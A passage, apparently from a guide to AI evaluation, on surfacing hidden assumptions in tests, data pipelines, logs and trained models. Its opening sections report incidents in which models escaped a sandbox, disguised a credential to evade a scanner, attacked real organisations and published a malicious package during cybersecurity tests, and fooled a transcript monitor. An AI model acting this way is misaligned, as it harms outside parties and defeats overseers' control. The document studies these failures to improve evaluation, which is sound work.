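OpenAI told METR on 11 November which version of the model was final. The next day, OpenAI warned that a bug might have affected that version, so METR collected its main results after the warning. METR also relied on assurances from OpenAI without verifying them, including that OpenAI had shared any tools known to improve performance drastically.

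### Longer runs

A longer run gives a model more chances to do something its developer does not want. Suppose that at each step a model has a 0.1% chance of trying to get around a restriction. The chance of at least one attempt in n steps is

1 − 0.999ⁿ

This is about 2% for a test of 20 steps and about 86% for a run of 2,000. The formula assumes that the steps are independent and that the chance is the same at every step, but the chance may rise as a run goes on.

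OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that could work alone for very long periods. During limited internal use, staff saw failures that the company's existing evaluations had not captured, and OpenAI paused access to the model.

In one case, the model was working on a public competition to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to Slack, the company's messaging system. The model instead followed the competition's instructions to post them on GitHub. Its sandbox, an isolated computing environment, was supposed to block this, but after an hour the model found a weakness in it and posted the results publicly.

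Earlier models had given up on posting to GitHub when they met the same restrictions. Their runs made the sandbox look secure, but showed only that those models had not got through it. The assumption that the sandbox would hold became false when OpenAI ran a more persistent model in it.

In another case, the model tried to retrieve other systems' private solutions to a problem. When a security scanner blocked it, the model disguised a login credential so that the scanner would not recognise it, and openly said that it was doing so. OpenAI argues that controls that approve one action at a time can miss a series of steps that each look acceptable but lead to something nobody would approve.

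OpenAI also found that its models retained instructions less well in long runs, and that training them to retain instructions kept their behaviour acceptable for longer. A short test, even repeated thousands of times, would miss this problem because each run would end before the model lost the instructions.

OpenAI built new evaluations from the failures and added a monitor that reviews the whole run and can pause it. It then replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. This is limited evidence, since the model did not always repeat the misbehavior when replayed, and the safeguards might miss kinds of failure that had not yet occurred. OpenAI restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention over the next several weeks.

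### Anthropic's cybersecurity tests

An evaluator can also be wrong about the test environment. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of a different test and reached Hugging Face's systems. Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own cybersecurity test runs and disclosed on 30 July, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. On 9 September, it disclosed a fourth incident in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

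The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a computer in a fictional scenario and retrieve hidden information, the flag. An outside company, Irregular, built all the environments. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration gave them access. No prompt specified which systems were in scope. Anthropic had switched off the cybersecurity safeguards that it normally ships with its models, which is standard in such tests because the aim is to measure the model's own ability.

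Anthropic attributed the open connection to a misunderstanding with Irregular and said neither company had known about it. Checking every route to the internet before the tests could have revealed it, as could live monitoring of the runs, some of which lasted more than a day.

| Model | What went wrong in the exercise | What the model did | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | It accidentally made its target unreachable, and the command for giving up did not work | Broke into an outside system and read one person's personal information | It used up its token budget |
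| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | A real company had almost the same name as the fictional target | Downloaded the company's user data and, in the most aggressive run, deleted a user's account | The company's system stopped responding |
| Claude Mythos 5 | A document in the exercise pointed towards a real public software repository | Published a malicious package, which 15 outside systems installed, and used one system's leaked credentials to enter a security company's database | The session timed out |
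| Internal research model | Its target shut down automatically after 24 hours | Attacked unrelated systems and got into one | It recognised a real company and stopped |

Anthropic believes that all 15 systems belonged to security companies that install new packages in isolation to check them. The repository removed the package within an hour.

Anthropic missed the January Opus 4.6 incident in its first review. It relied on an AI agent to find the relevant transcripts, and the agent overlooked a set of runs that also had internet access. Anthropic noticed these runs in August while collecting transcripts for METR, which had agreed to investigate independently.

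Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many evaluations unrelated to cybersecurity. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts for a Claude model to review. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity. Finding those four again is some evidence that the search works, but Anthropic already knew about them. The search could still have missed an incident that left fewer traces or that the reviewing model misjudged.

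### How the explanation changed

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, in which a model does not behave as its developers intend. The models had been misinformed, and in their written reasoning they often called the internet a simulation. Anthropic concluded that the models attacked real systems because they believed those systems were part of the exercise.

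In September, Anthropic withdrew that explanation and said it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based on what the models said. It now also describes two failures in the models themselves. One is biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and the other is recklessness, a willingness to risk harm to finish a task.

The July explanation never fitted Opus 4.7 well, because the model's reasoning described the target as a real company with real users. It assumed it was allowed to attack the company because it could reach it from the exercise and the name matched. The early version of Opus 4.6 also never called its surroundings simulated, though it treated the systems it attacked as part of the exercise. For these two models, the lack of a stated scope probably mattered more than the false statement about the internet.

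Anthropic tested such explanations by changing what the model saw at some point in a transcript and letting it continue from there. Opus 4.7 acted against the real company in about 69% of unmodified reruns. Adding a record of a long-established business barely changed the rate (67%). A banner saying that access was not permitted cut the rate to 23%, and in almost all of those remaining cases the model only read pages or data. A forceful note from the operator cut the rate to zero.

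Mythos 5 said that its environment was simulated, but Anthropic found reasons to doubt that it had weighed the evidence fairly. Separate copies of the model, shown each piece of evidence on its own, judged 79% of it to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model's reasoning clearly made that judgment for about 1% of its actions. At the point where the model was about to commit to publishing the package, stronger evidence of a real system raised the share of reruns in which it said the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but it continued about as often as before.

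Mythos 5 did not act on strong hints that the system was on the public internet. When reruns included one line stating this unambiguously, the model did not publish the package by its original route, although in 22% of those reruns it looked for a simulated way to publish it.

The internal research model seemed more likely to stop. When Anthropic changed its instructions to let it end a broken task without penalty, it stopped in every rerun within four turns of finding its target gone. But it may have stopped in the original run by luck. When Anthropic replayed that moment, the model backed down within ten turns only 5.5% of the time.

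Both the environment and the models therefore contributed to the incidents. A sealed network would have prevented all four, and a statement of scope or a working way to give up might have prevented some. But a model that finds strong evidence that its target is real should stop or ask, whatever its prompt says. The details call for some caution because Anthropic was reporting on its own models, and the reruns began partway through transcripts that already contained many of the model's earlier steps.

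Anthropic's safety audits before release had not revealed misbehaviour this severe. They had never included a cybersecurity exercise that showed signs of being both simulated and real and that could not be solved within its scope. Anthropic has since built one, in which Claude Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. These figures suggest that Mythos 5 is unusually reckless, but they do not measure how often any of the models would do harm in ordinary use, because the automated auditor was trying to provoke bad behaviour and, whenever one of the newer models misbehaved, its output had correctly described its surroundings as simulated.

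The choice of model version may have contributed. Anthropic had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with exercises that reward a model for accepting that a task is impossible and one without. The version without them scored slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the variation Anthropic had seen before, and employees found that version much more usable. Anthropic released it and now considers leaving the exercises out a mistake.

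Anthropic's customers use its models with safeguards that the tests lacked. Anthropic found that the filters on Claude Fable 5 would have blocked the three incidents it disclosed in July. A separate monitor, which reviews transcripts afterwards, would probably have missed Mythos 5's actions. It flagged about 1% of them when it had access to the model's reasoning and about 50% when it did not, apparently because it treated as true the reasoning's repeated claims that the environment was a simulation.

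### When internet access is intentional

Problems can also arise when testers give models internet access on purpose. The *Incident Report* published by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in August 2026 describes a test in which AISI gave models internet access so that they could download tools. In 10 of 122 runs, a model took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. Nine of those 10 runs were among the 43 with Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

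In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented people to press for the code's approval. A human maintainer refused. AISI has found no resulting harm, but says that in several cases the outcome depended on someone being vigilant.

Some of AISI's prompts contained an error that led the model to conclude that it could not solve the task within the rules. The error can explain only part of the rule-breaking, because the model also broke the rules in some runs where it had everything it needed. AISI had not told the agents to avoid such actions, because it had not been clear that models with safety training needed this instruction. It had also judged open internet access to be an acceptable risk for earlier models, and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. AISI no longer grants internet access by default.

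Anthropic now asks outside evaluators to confirm before every test that the network is sealed and to check that the task can be solved. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it also asks them to state what is in scope and to phrase limits as instructions. "You do not have internet access" only describes the environment, so a model that finds a connection anyway has no instruction about whether to use it. The instruction "You should not access the internet" still applies if someone has left the connection open.

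A model may still disregard the instruction as a run goes on. When Anthropic reminded Mythos 5 of the task's scope right before a harmful step, the model stopped in 90% of reruns, compared with 40% when the reminder came three turns earlier. Anthropic therefore also asks evaluators to monitor the whole run and end it if the model goes out of scope.

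## Finding assumptions in code, pipelines and project records

The transcripts of Anthropic's cybersecurity tests contained evidence of an open internet connection for months before anyone searched them. Other development artefacts, meaning anything a team produces while building and testing a system, can also show what the team assumed. The examples in this table are invented.

| Artefact | What it can reveal | Example |
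|---|---|---|
| Preprocessing code | Which cases and details the team thought it could ignore | A line deletes patients with no recorded age |
| Configuration files | The conditions in which the team expected the system to run | A setting fixes the camera's height at 1.4 metres |
| Data schema (a list of a dataset's columns and the values each may hold) | Which values the team thought possible | Age must be between 18 and 110 |
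| Tests | What the team counted as good enough | A test passes if accuracy is above 50% |
| Commit messages (programmers' notes on their changes) | Why someone changed something | "Skip night images, labels too noisy" |
| Issue reports | Where an assumption has already failed | A user reports a crash on a different graphics card |
| Labelling instructions | What a label means | Annotators ignore pedestrians who are more than half hidden |
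| Run logs | The conditions in which a test really ran | A command fails because a program is missing |

### Four lines of an invented pipeline

Suppose a hospital trains a model to warn staff about patients who are likely to deteriorate. The model uses blood results and doctors' notes, and the program that prepares them contains these lines:

```python
records = records.dropna(subset=["age"])
records["crp"] = records["crp"].clip(upper=100)
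train, test = train_test_split(records, test_size=0.2)
tokens = tokenizer(list(train["note"]), truncation=True, max_length=512)
```

The first line deletes every patient without a recorded age. This is harmless only if those patients are like the others, or if the model will never be used on such patients. To test this, an evaluator can compare how often patients with and without a recorded age deteriorate. Suppose 200 of 10,000 patients have no recorded age, many because they arrived unconscious and without identification. If 20% of them deteriorate, compared with 4% of the rest, the line removes 2% of all patients but 9% of those who deteriorate. A claim that the model catches nine out of ten deteriorating patients would then not cover some of the most urgent cases.

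CRP is a protein in the blood that rises with inflammation. The second line changes any reading above 100 milligrams per litre to 100, so someone assumed that higher readings are errors or add no useful information. Severe infections can push CRP above 300, but the cap makes a patient at 350 look the same as one at 110. An evaluator can test this assumption by checking what range the laboratory's equipment can measure and whether patients deteriorate more often at 300 than at 110. If they do, the hospital should doubt any claim that the model puts the sickest patients first.

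Splitting the records at random assumes that dates do not matter. The test patients then come from the same months as the training patients, and one patient's visits can end up in both sets. But the hospital wants to know how often the model will be wrong next year. Training on the earlier years and testing on the latest one would estimate this better, and a clear rise in errors would mean that the original error rate is too low.

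The last line keeps only the first 512 tokens of each note, roughly 380 words of English, and the program shortens the test notes the same way. This assumes that the rest of a long note adds nothing, but many doctors put their assessment and plan at the end. The cutoff therefore casts doubt on the claim that the model takes the doctor's own concerns into account. An evaluator could count the notes that exceed the limit and check whether the model does better with the last 512 tokens than with the first.

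An ordinary test score would not expose these problems, because the test records go through the same program.

The code also does not show what its author believed. If the laboratory's equipment cannot measure CRP above 100, the second line does no harm. Reading code therefore raises questions, some of which an evaluator can answer from the data and others that only the team can answer.

### Assumptions in comments, commits and issues

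Developers sometimes write an assumption next to the code that depends on it, where few outsiders will look. In *Self-Claimed Assumptions in Deep Learning Frameworks*, Yang, Liang and colleagues (2021) searched the code comments of nine frameworks (software libraries such as Keras and TensorFlow) for "assume", "assumption" and related words. After discarding irrelevant matches, such as variables with "assumed" in their names, they found 3,084 assumptions in 1,775 of 49,844 files. TensorFlow had 1,460 of them, and Keras, a far smaller library, had eight.

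The researchers classed most of these assumptions as valid, but they used that label whenever a comment contained no sign of doubt, whether or not anyone had checked the assumption. Other comments include a condition. In one from TensorFlow, a developer assumes that a buffer always holds some data until the end of a pass through the dataset, but notes that this might not be true if the data arrive too slowly.

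A few of the comments help explain what a test result means. In PaddlePaddle, another of the frameworks, a developer noted that random answers would give an accuracy of about 0.33 and assumed that a valid accuracy is at least 0.5. The test below the comment passes any model with an accuracy above 0.5. Someone who saw only the passing result would not know that the model could be wrong almost half the time.

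Of the 3,084 assumptions, 806 repeat the wording of another. If one turns out to be false, developers have to find every copy, and searching for the exact words may miss some. For example, two TensorFlow comments are identical except that one has "both operands" and the other has "the two operands".

Issue reports can show what happens when users do not know about an assumption. TensorFlow 2.0 relied on the assumption that any tensor, or array of numbers, could be copied between devices, such as from a processor to a graphics card. This was false for some kinds of data, and users reported the resulting failures in November 2019. Developers took more than nine months to close one report, and another was still open after 17 months.

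These frameworks are general-purpose tools, and most of the categories in the study concern software, such as memory, devices and array shapes. Assumptions about datasets and users appear only under "miscellaneous". A similar search of a hospital's or carmaker's own code would probably be more useful to a safety evaluator.

*Automatic Identification and Extraction of Assumptions on GitHub* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2023) describes a later tool from the same group, Assumption Miner, which searches issues, commit messages and pull requests (proposed changes to the code). In tests on Keras and TensorFlow, 1,961 of its 2,066 keyword matches were real assumptions, a precision of 94.9%. This figure does not indicate recall, the share of all assumptions that the tool finds, because a keyword search misses assumptions expressed in other words.

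Assumption Miner therefore also has a classifier for "potential assumptions", which are sentences that express an expectation, guess or suspicion without using the keywords. An example is "The system will not crash under heavy load". The researchers built the classifier by training ALBERT, a small language model, on sentences they had labelled by hand. The reported accuracy of 94.5% is probably a little too high, because the researchers used the test data to pick the best result from a long training run.

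### The AssuEval comparison

Yang and colleagues then used the AssuEval dataset to compare several models on this task. It has 5,118 sentences of each of three kinds: explicit assumptions, potential assumptions and sentences that are neither. The researchers trained ALBERT and seven older kinds of classifier on 80% of the sentences and tested them on the rest. The chat models received definitions and labelling rules but no training on the dataset. The scores are F1 scores, which combine precision P and recall R:

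F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

| Model | F1 |
|---|---|
| ALBERT, trained on AssuEval | 0.958 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.886 |
| GPT-4 | 0.765 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 0.737 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.621 |
| Decision tree, the best of the older classifiers | 0.604 |

This ranking is now mainly of historical interest because the chat models date from 2022 to 2024, and today's are much more capable. Some of their mistakes were basic, such as when Claude 3.5 Sonnet justified an answer by citing the word "assumption" in a sentence that did not contain it, which it sometimes did. Other mistakes matter little in practice, since an evaluator may not care whether an assumption is explicit or potential. When the researchers merged those two categories, GPT-3.5's score rose from 0.62 to 0.77.

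ALBERT's lead may also come partly from how the researchers built the dataset. About 71% of the explicit assumptions came from issues, 79% of the potential ones from pull requests, and 82% of the other sentences from commit messages. People write commit messages more tersely ("Fix shape error") than issues. A model trained on these sentences could therefore score well partly by recognising their source, which a chat model given only the definitions could not learn to do. Yang and colleagues argue that the distribution of sources does not matter for their study, but a test on sentences from a single source would settle the question.

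The equal numbers of assumptions and ordinary sentences are also unrealistic. In the two projects, which contain more than a million sentences, ordinary sentences far outnumber assumptions, so even a small rate of false alarms would give an evaluator many irrelevant results to read.

ALBERT processes at most 128 tokens of a sentence, much as the hospital's program processes at most 512 tokens of a note. The researchers had evidence that ALBERT's limit does little harm, because at least 96% of the sentences of each kind have fewer than 50 words.

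All these tools look for assumptions that somebody put into words. Yang and colleagues leave to future work the implicit assumptions that a reader would have to infer from context. If nobody on the driving project mentioned that they didn't drive the camera car on wet days, none of the tools could find this in the project's messages.

### Inferring a schema from the data

Some methods examine the data instead of what people wrote about them. Zinkevich, Polyzotis and colleagues (2019), in *Data Validation for Machine Learning*, argue that errors in input data can cancel out any gains from a better algorithm, so engineers should look after the data as carefully as the algorithm. One way to do so is to infer a schema:

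1. A program summarises each column of a trusted sample, including its type, its range and how often it is empty.
2. It turns the summary into rules, for example that age is a whole number from 18 to 97 and never missing.
3. A developer corrects the rules.
4. The program checks each new batch of data against them and reports any departures.

TensorFlow has a tool of this kind that checks both training data and the data a running system receives. Its guide lists faults these checks can help find, including a column that gives the model the right answer and preprocessing that does not match the data a reused model was trained on.

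The third step matters because a program can misinterpret a column. If the hospital records arrival by ambulance as 1 and arrival on foot as 2, the program may treat the column as a quantity unless the developer marks it as a set of codes.

An inferred schema makes the team's assumptions visible but does not show whether they are right. The minimum age of 18 might reflect a policy of treating only adults, or it might mean that no child was in the sample. In either case, the program would flag the first record of a child, and someone would have to decide what to do.

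Range checks miss changes that stay within the range. Some laboratories report CRP in milligrams per decilitre, which gives numbers ten times smaller than milligrams per litre. If the hospital's laboratory switched to that unit, a dangerous reading of 90 would become 9 and would still pass the check that CRP lies between 0 and 100. Comparing the average with that of earlier batches would reveal the change.

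Amazon's Deequ treats rules about data as unit tests, the small automatic checks that programmers write for code. According to *deequ data quality validation for machine learning pipelines*, Deequ can suggest rules from a profile of a dataset and set thresholds from past measurements. For example, if 1% to 3% of ages have been missing every week, it could raise an alarm when 10% are missing.

Engineers soon ignore a tool that raises too many false alarms. *Automatic and Precise Data Validation for Machine Learning* (Shankar, Fawaz and colleagues, 2023) reports a method that averaged 2.1 times the precision of an earlier one in a case study at a large technology company. The ratio alone does not show whether the alarms were reliable, since precision could have risen from 10% to 21% or from 40% to 84%.

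### Data linters and pipeline inspection

Linters flag suspicious lines of code, and some researchers have built similar tools for datasets. *The Data Linter* (Hynes and Sculley, 2017) describes a tool that looks for likely problems in a dataset and suggests better ways to represent the data for a particular type of model. The tool applies known good practice, so it can help a developer who does not know, for example, that a certain model handles very large numbers badly.

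A newer linter, described by Snorrason, Garg and colleagues in *Datalab*, uses a trained model to find problems such as label errors, outliers, near-duplicates and samples that are not independent of each other. For example, if the model predicts with high confidence that an image labelled "empty road" contains a pedestrian, someone should look at the image.

This approach works best for scattered mistakes. The asthma patients in the pneumonia records would probably not have stood out, because most of them really had survived, and a model trained on the records would have predicted that.

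A pipeline inspector follows data through the program that prepares them, whereas a linter examines the finished dataset. *Lightweight Inspection of Data Preprocessing in Native Machine Learning Pipelines* (Grafberger, Stoyanovich and Schelter) describes mlinspect, a library that extracts a graph of how data flow through preprocessing code and uses it to look for problems. In a graph of the hospital's program, one step would be the line that deletes patients without an age. An inspector could compare the patients before and after that step and report that the share of emergency admissions had fallen.

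An inspection tool that also tracks which original records went into each result can check directly whether a patient appears in both the training and test data. Evaluators need access to the code, and usually the data, to use these methods, and companies seldom give outsiders that access.

### Detecting leakage in notebooks

Leakage between training and test data often leaves a recognisable pattern in code. *Data Leakage in Notebooks* (Yang, Brower-Sinning and colleagues, 2022) presents a detector for such leakage in notebooks, which are documents that hold code, results and notes in separate cells. Data scientists do much of their work in them. The paper's first author, Chenyang Yang, is not the Chen Yang who led the studies of written assumptions.

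The researchers show how much one misplaced line of code can inflate test accuracy. They generated 200 examples with 10,000 random inputs each and randomly assigned each example to one of two classes. No model can predict these classes better than chance, so accuracy should be about 50%. But the program used all 200 examples to choose the 25 inputs that best matched the classes before splitting the data into training and test sets, and the model's test accuracy was 76%.

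The detector reads the code without running it. It first traces how each table of data leads to the next, and classifies the operations in between. Replacing each missing value with zero affects one row at a time and cannot pass information between rows. Calculating an average combines many rows, so it can. The detector then finds the commands that train and test each model, traces their data back to the source, and looks for three patterns:

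- The training data include test data, or copies of them.
- The program used test data to prepare the training data, as in the random example.
- The program tested models repeatedly on the same data and never on fresh data, so the developer may have picked the model that happened to suit that test.

To measure the detector's accuracy, one researcher checked 100 randomly chosen notebooks for leakage by hand and consulted a second researcher wherever the detector disagreed. This led them to correct the manual labels of seven notebooks, which suggests that people also find leakage hard to spot. The detector could analyse 94 of the notebooks. It reported 41 cases of leakage, of which 40 were real (97.6% precision), and missed 19 (67.8% recall).

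Yang and colleagues also report an accuracy of 92.9%, but this figure is less informative. Checking 94 notebooks for three patterns gives 282 possible cases, of which only 59 were real, so a detector that never reported anything would have been 79% accurate. An evaluator can trust nearly all of this detector's warnings, but a notebook with no warnings may still contain one of the patterns.

The researchers then ran the detector on 107,603 notebooks from GitHub and found at least one pattern in 29.6% of them. The figure was 33.0% for student assignments and 16.2% for tutorials. In two popular competitions on Kaggle, a site where people compete to build the most accurate model, more than half of the most upvoted notebooks had used test data in preparing the training data. Not all of this leakage matters, because preparing training and test data together often changes the score very little,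 and some developers may have had a fresh test set outside the notebook.

The detector would not flag the random split in the hospital's program. Yang and colleagues exclude incorrect splits of time-dependent data, as well as inputs that give away the answer, because detecting either requires understanding what the data mean. The detector also relies on the assumption that most splits are done correctly. If a programmer put rows 1 to 100 in one set and everything from row 51 onwards in the other, the detector would treat the two sets as separate. The researchers accepted this because such mistakes are rare and checking for them would slow the tool down.

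A saved notebook may also not match what its author ran, because people can run the cells in any order. *A Systematic Literature Review of Software Engineering Research on Jupyter Notebook* (2025) notes that running them in the wrong order can cause leakage. It describes a method by Negrini and colleagues that builds a graph of the operations in the order the cells ran.

In *LeakageDetector 2.0*, Truong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) turned the 2022 detector into an extension for a popular code editor and added automatic repairs. They reused the detector's published accuracy figures instead of measuring accuracy again, which assumes that nothing they added affects the results. They tried the extension on 31 files and with three student volunteers. Some repairs are only partial. For example, when a developer has tested repeatedly on the same data, the extension inserts a command to load a new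 test set, but the developer still has to find one.

Outsiders who cannot see the code have to infer leakage from the model's behaviour, which is harder. *Keep Evaluation Fair* (2026) presents a method for doing this on tests of programming ability, with an average precision of 0.67 and recall of 0.65 across eight benchmarks. On average, about a third of its warnings are wrong, so outsiders can use them only to decide where to look. The two detectors look for different kinds of leakage, so their scores are not directly comparable.

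### Reading the logs of test runs

The methods described so far examine how a team built a system, while a run log can show whether the test conditions were what the evaluators believed. A full log for an AI agent contains everything the agent received, each step it took, the responses from its tools, and its final answer and grade. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue that evaluators cannot interpret an agent's score without reading such logs.

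Test scores can be too high or too low. Some agents in hacking tests found the answers in blog posts, and some programming agents copied the solution from a later version of the project that was still in its history. Other agents failed for reasons unrelated to their ability. In one hacking test, researchers raised performance by 10% by installing missing software packages. AISI found that it had underestimated some models' hacking ability because the test counted refusals as failures.

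Kirgis and colleagues also examined a whole benchmark, τ-Bench Airline, in which an agent handles requests from a simulated airline customer. The agent has to follow a written policy and can change bookings in a database. They used runs from 13 models and first looked for tasks that almost no agent completed and tasks on which more capable agents did relatively badly. They then gave two language models the logs, the policy and the answer key, and asked them whether each failed attempt should have counted as correct. Finally, they checked every task by hand.

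They found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks. In nine, the expected answer conflicted with the policy, for example by requiring the agent to cancel a flight when the policy did not allow it. Eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had errors in the database or the grading. Without these tasks, the average share of tasks that a model completed in all five attempts rose from 20.8% to 40.0%.

Removing the hardest tasks from any test raises the average, so this increase alone does not show that the tasks were faulty. The two averages imply a success rate of about 1.6% on the excluded tasks, which could mean that the grading made success nearly impossible or that the tasks were just very hard. Better evidence is that a team at Amazon had separately checked the same benchmark and flagged 24 tasks, including 20 of the 25 excluded tasks.

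A safety problem was also visible in the logs but not in the overall scores. In 13 of the sound tasks, the simulated customer pressed the agent to break the policy. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash had similar overall scores, but GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to give in and grant an improper refund, credit or upgrade. A company that relied on the scores would be assuming that its customers press the agent no harder than the simulated ones did.

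Reading every log by hand takes too long, so the reliability of model judges matters. GPT-5 found 23 of the 25 faulty tasks that the manual check had identified, but also flagged 12 sound ones (precision 0.66, recall 0.92). Claude Sonnet 4.5 found 24 and wrongly flagged nine (precision 0.73, recall 0.96). These models are newer than those in the AssuEval comparison, and their task was harder in one respect, because nobody had written down the false assumption that the answer key was right. They are useful for a first pass if a person checks what they flag.

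Kirgis and colleagues recommend deciding on the purpose of the analysis first, because it determines which errors matter most. An evaluator looking for a rare disaster, such as an agent deleting a database, should accept many false alarms to avoid missing one. Anthropic similarly started with a broad scan for signs of internet access when it searched its transcripts after the cybersecurity incidents. An evaluator estimating how often agents cheat needs a judge that rarely raises false alarms and rarely misses cheating. In both cases, the log must include the agent's full instructions, because an evaluator needs to know the rules to tell whether the agent broke them.

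Better test design is not enough on its own. It could have prevented most of the faults in τ-Bench, but other researchers had already been using the benchmark to compare models before anyone found them. Kirgis and colleagues add that designers cannot foresee every shortcut, especially as agents become more capable. A model judge can also be wrong in much the same way as the test it is checking. Anthropic's monitor, for example, accepted Mythos 5's claims that its surroundings were simulated. Checking a sample of the judge's decisions by hand reduces this risk, but uses up some of the time the judge was supposed to save.

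### What no artefact records

If nobody on a team thinks of wheelchair users, the project will probably contain no code, comment or test about them. A reader can notice such a gap only by comparing the project's artefacts with an outside source, such as a list of the people who use a road. Similarly, an evaluator who already suspected that the weather mattered could check for the missing wet days by comparing the dates of the images with local weather records.

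Some assumptions depend on facts the team never had. The pneumonia records did not show that asthmatics had gone straight to intensive care, so someone had to ask the doctors.

Other assumptions are about things that have not happened yet. A carmaker could search all its files and still not know how closely drivers will watch the road once the car brakes by itself.

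## Finding assumptions in the trained model and in its failures

If a project's records don't mention fog or wheelchair users, an evaluator may still be able to examine the trained model or run it. One approach is to choose an acceptable output and calculate which inputs lead to it. Another is to run the system in many conditions until it fails, then work out which assumption was false when it failed.

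### Working backwards through one neuron

A neural network consists of layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds a constant called a bias, and usually passes the total through a fixed function. Take a neuron with one input, x, and the output

max(0, 2x − 1)

Suppose the output has to be at least 3. Because 3 is more than zero, 2x − 1 must be at least 3, so x must be at least 2.

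The requirement that the output be at least 3 is a postcondition, and x ≥ 2 is its weakest precondition. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Loop Invariant Generation via Weakest Precondition Reasoning* (2025) defines a weakest precondition as the most general condition that, if true before a program runs, guarantees the postcondition afterwards. The condition x ≥ 5 would also guarantee the postcondition, but it excludes inputs such as 4 that meet the requirement. Anyone who relies on this neuron to produce 3 or more is assuming that x is at least 2, even if they have never done the calculation.

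This is harder with two inputs. Separate limits on x and y can't express the requirement x + y ≥ 3, because x can be 0 only if y is at least 3. In a large network, the acceptable inputs can form a very complicated region. *Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification* (2025) describes computing the exact region as intractable and approximates it instead. A safety guarantee requires an approximation from the inside, which leaves out some acceptable inputs but contains no unacceptable ones. An approximation from the outside contains all the acceptable inputs but also some unacceptable ones. *PREMAP* (2024) reports inside approximations that reached the target of covering 90% of the true region for all nine networks in one control task, but these networks had few inputs.

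### How DeepInfer works

Ahmed, Gao and Rajan (2024), in *Inferring Data Preconditions from Deep Learning Models for Trustworthy Prediction in Deployment*, describe DeepInfer, a tool that calculates much rougher conditions and uses them to decide whether to trust a prediction. One of their examples is a network that predicts from eight measurements whether a patient has diabetes. DeepInfer works as follows:

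1. The user chooses a postcondition. Ahmed and colleagues required an output of at least 0.95.
2. Starting at the last layer, the tool reverses the layer's function and weights to get a condition on each of the layer's inputs.
3. It uses those conditions as the postcondition for the layer before, and repeats this until it has a condition on each of the patient's eight measurements.
4. It counts how often a validation set, which is data kept out of training, violates each condition. The average count per measurement becomes the threshold.
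5. It counts violations in new data and compares each measurement's count with the threshold. If few or no measurements exceed it, the tool labels the prediction correct. If most do, it labels the prediction incorrect. It can also answer "uncertain".

Most layers have no exact inverse because they have different numbers of inputs and outputs. DeepInfer therefore uses a least-squares inverse, which picks a single solution where many exist. For x + y ≥ 3, it would pick x = y = 1.5 and produce the conditions x ≥ 1.5 and y ≥ 1.5. An input with x = 3 and y = 1 meets the original requirement but violates y ≥ 1.5.

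The paper's printed formula for a linear layer also subtracts the bias after dividing by the weight, when it should subtract it first. For 2x − 1 ≥ 3, it gives x ≥ 2.5, but the correct condition is x ≥ 2. This may be only a misprint, but even a corrected formula would give approximate conditions, so DeepInfer's results are not guarantees.

### DeepInfer's test results

Ahmed and colleagues tested DeepInfer on 29 networks and four datasets covering diabetes patients, house prices, bank customers and loan applicants. They compared it with SelfChecker, from *Self-Checking Deep Neural Networks in Deployment* (Xiao, Beschastnikh and colleagues, 2021). SelfChecker records what each layer's activity looks like for each class of training example. For each new input, it finds the class that each selected layer's activity most resembles, and raises an alarm if most of these layers disagree with the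 network's final answer.

For the more accurate networks, Ahmed and colleagues report a recall of 0.98 and an F1 score of 0.84 for DeepInfer, against 0.59 and 0.52 for SelfChecker. The researchers counted each correct prediction that a tool accepted as a true positive, so neither measure is a rate of catching errors. A recall of 0.98 means that DeepInfer accepted 98% of the correct predictions, but it does not show how many wrong ones the tool also accepted.

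One diabetes network was right about 119 of 153 patients and wrong about 34. DeepInfer accepted 118 of the correct predictions and 33 of the wrong ones, for an F1 score of 0.87. A tool that accepted every prediction without checking anything would have scored

2 × 119 / (2 × 119 + 34) = 0.875

A hospital using DeepInfer would have caught one of this network's 34 mistakes. The paper is also inconsistent about this network, since another table shows DeepInfer labelling 43 of the same 153 predictions as incorrect.

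Ahmed and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.88 between violated conditions and wrong predictions, but they seem to have compared totals across the 29 networks. The bank data had 2,116 customers with 28 features each, and the diabetes data had 153 patients with eight, so the bank data would tend to have more of both even if violations and errors were unrelated.

The comparison with SelfChecker is no more informative, because SelfChecker produced no output for five of the networks and gave the same verdict on every prediction for 15 others. It was designed for image classifiers, where Xiao and colleagues found that it raised alarms on 60.56% of wrong predictions and 2.04% of correct ones.

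In *Evaluating Deep Neural Networks in Deployment*, Pinconschi, Abreu and colleagues (2024) tried to reproduce both sets of results. They obtained nearly the same figures for SelfChecker on the one image network available to them. They matched DeepInfer's counts on the diabetes and house-price datasets but not on the other two, and concluded that they lacked the information to reproduce the table comparing the two tools. They also found that the DeepInfer and SelfChecker papers define a "positive" in opposite ways.

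Their own comparison ranked DeepInfer first on average, but its counts are inconsistent. The counts for DeepInfer imply that one bank network made 648 wrong predictions, when it actually made 202. So there is little reliable evidence that DeepInfer can identify wrong predictions, although calculating backwards from an output is still a sound idea for small networks.

### Learning an envelope from the data

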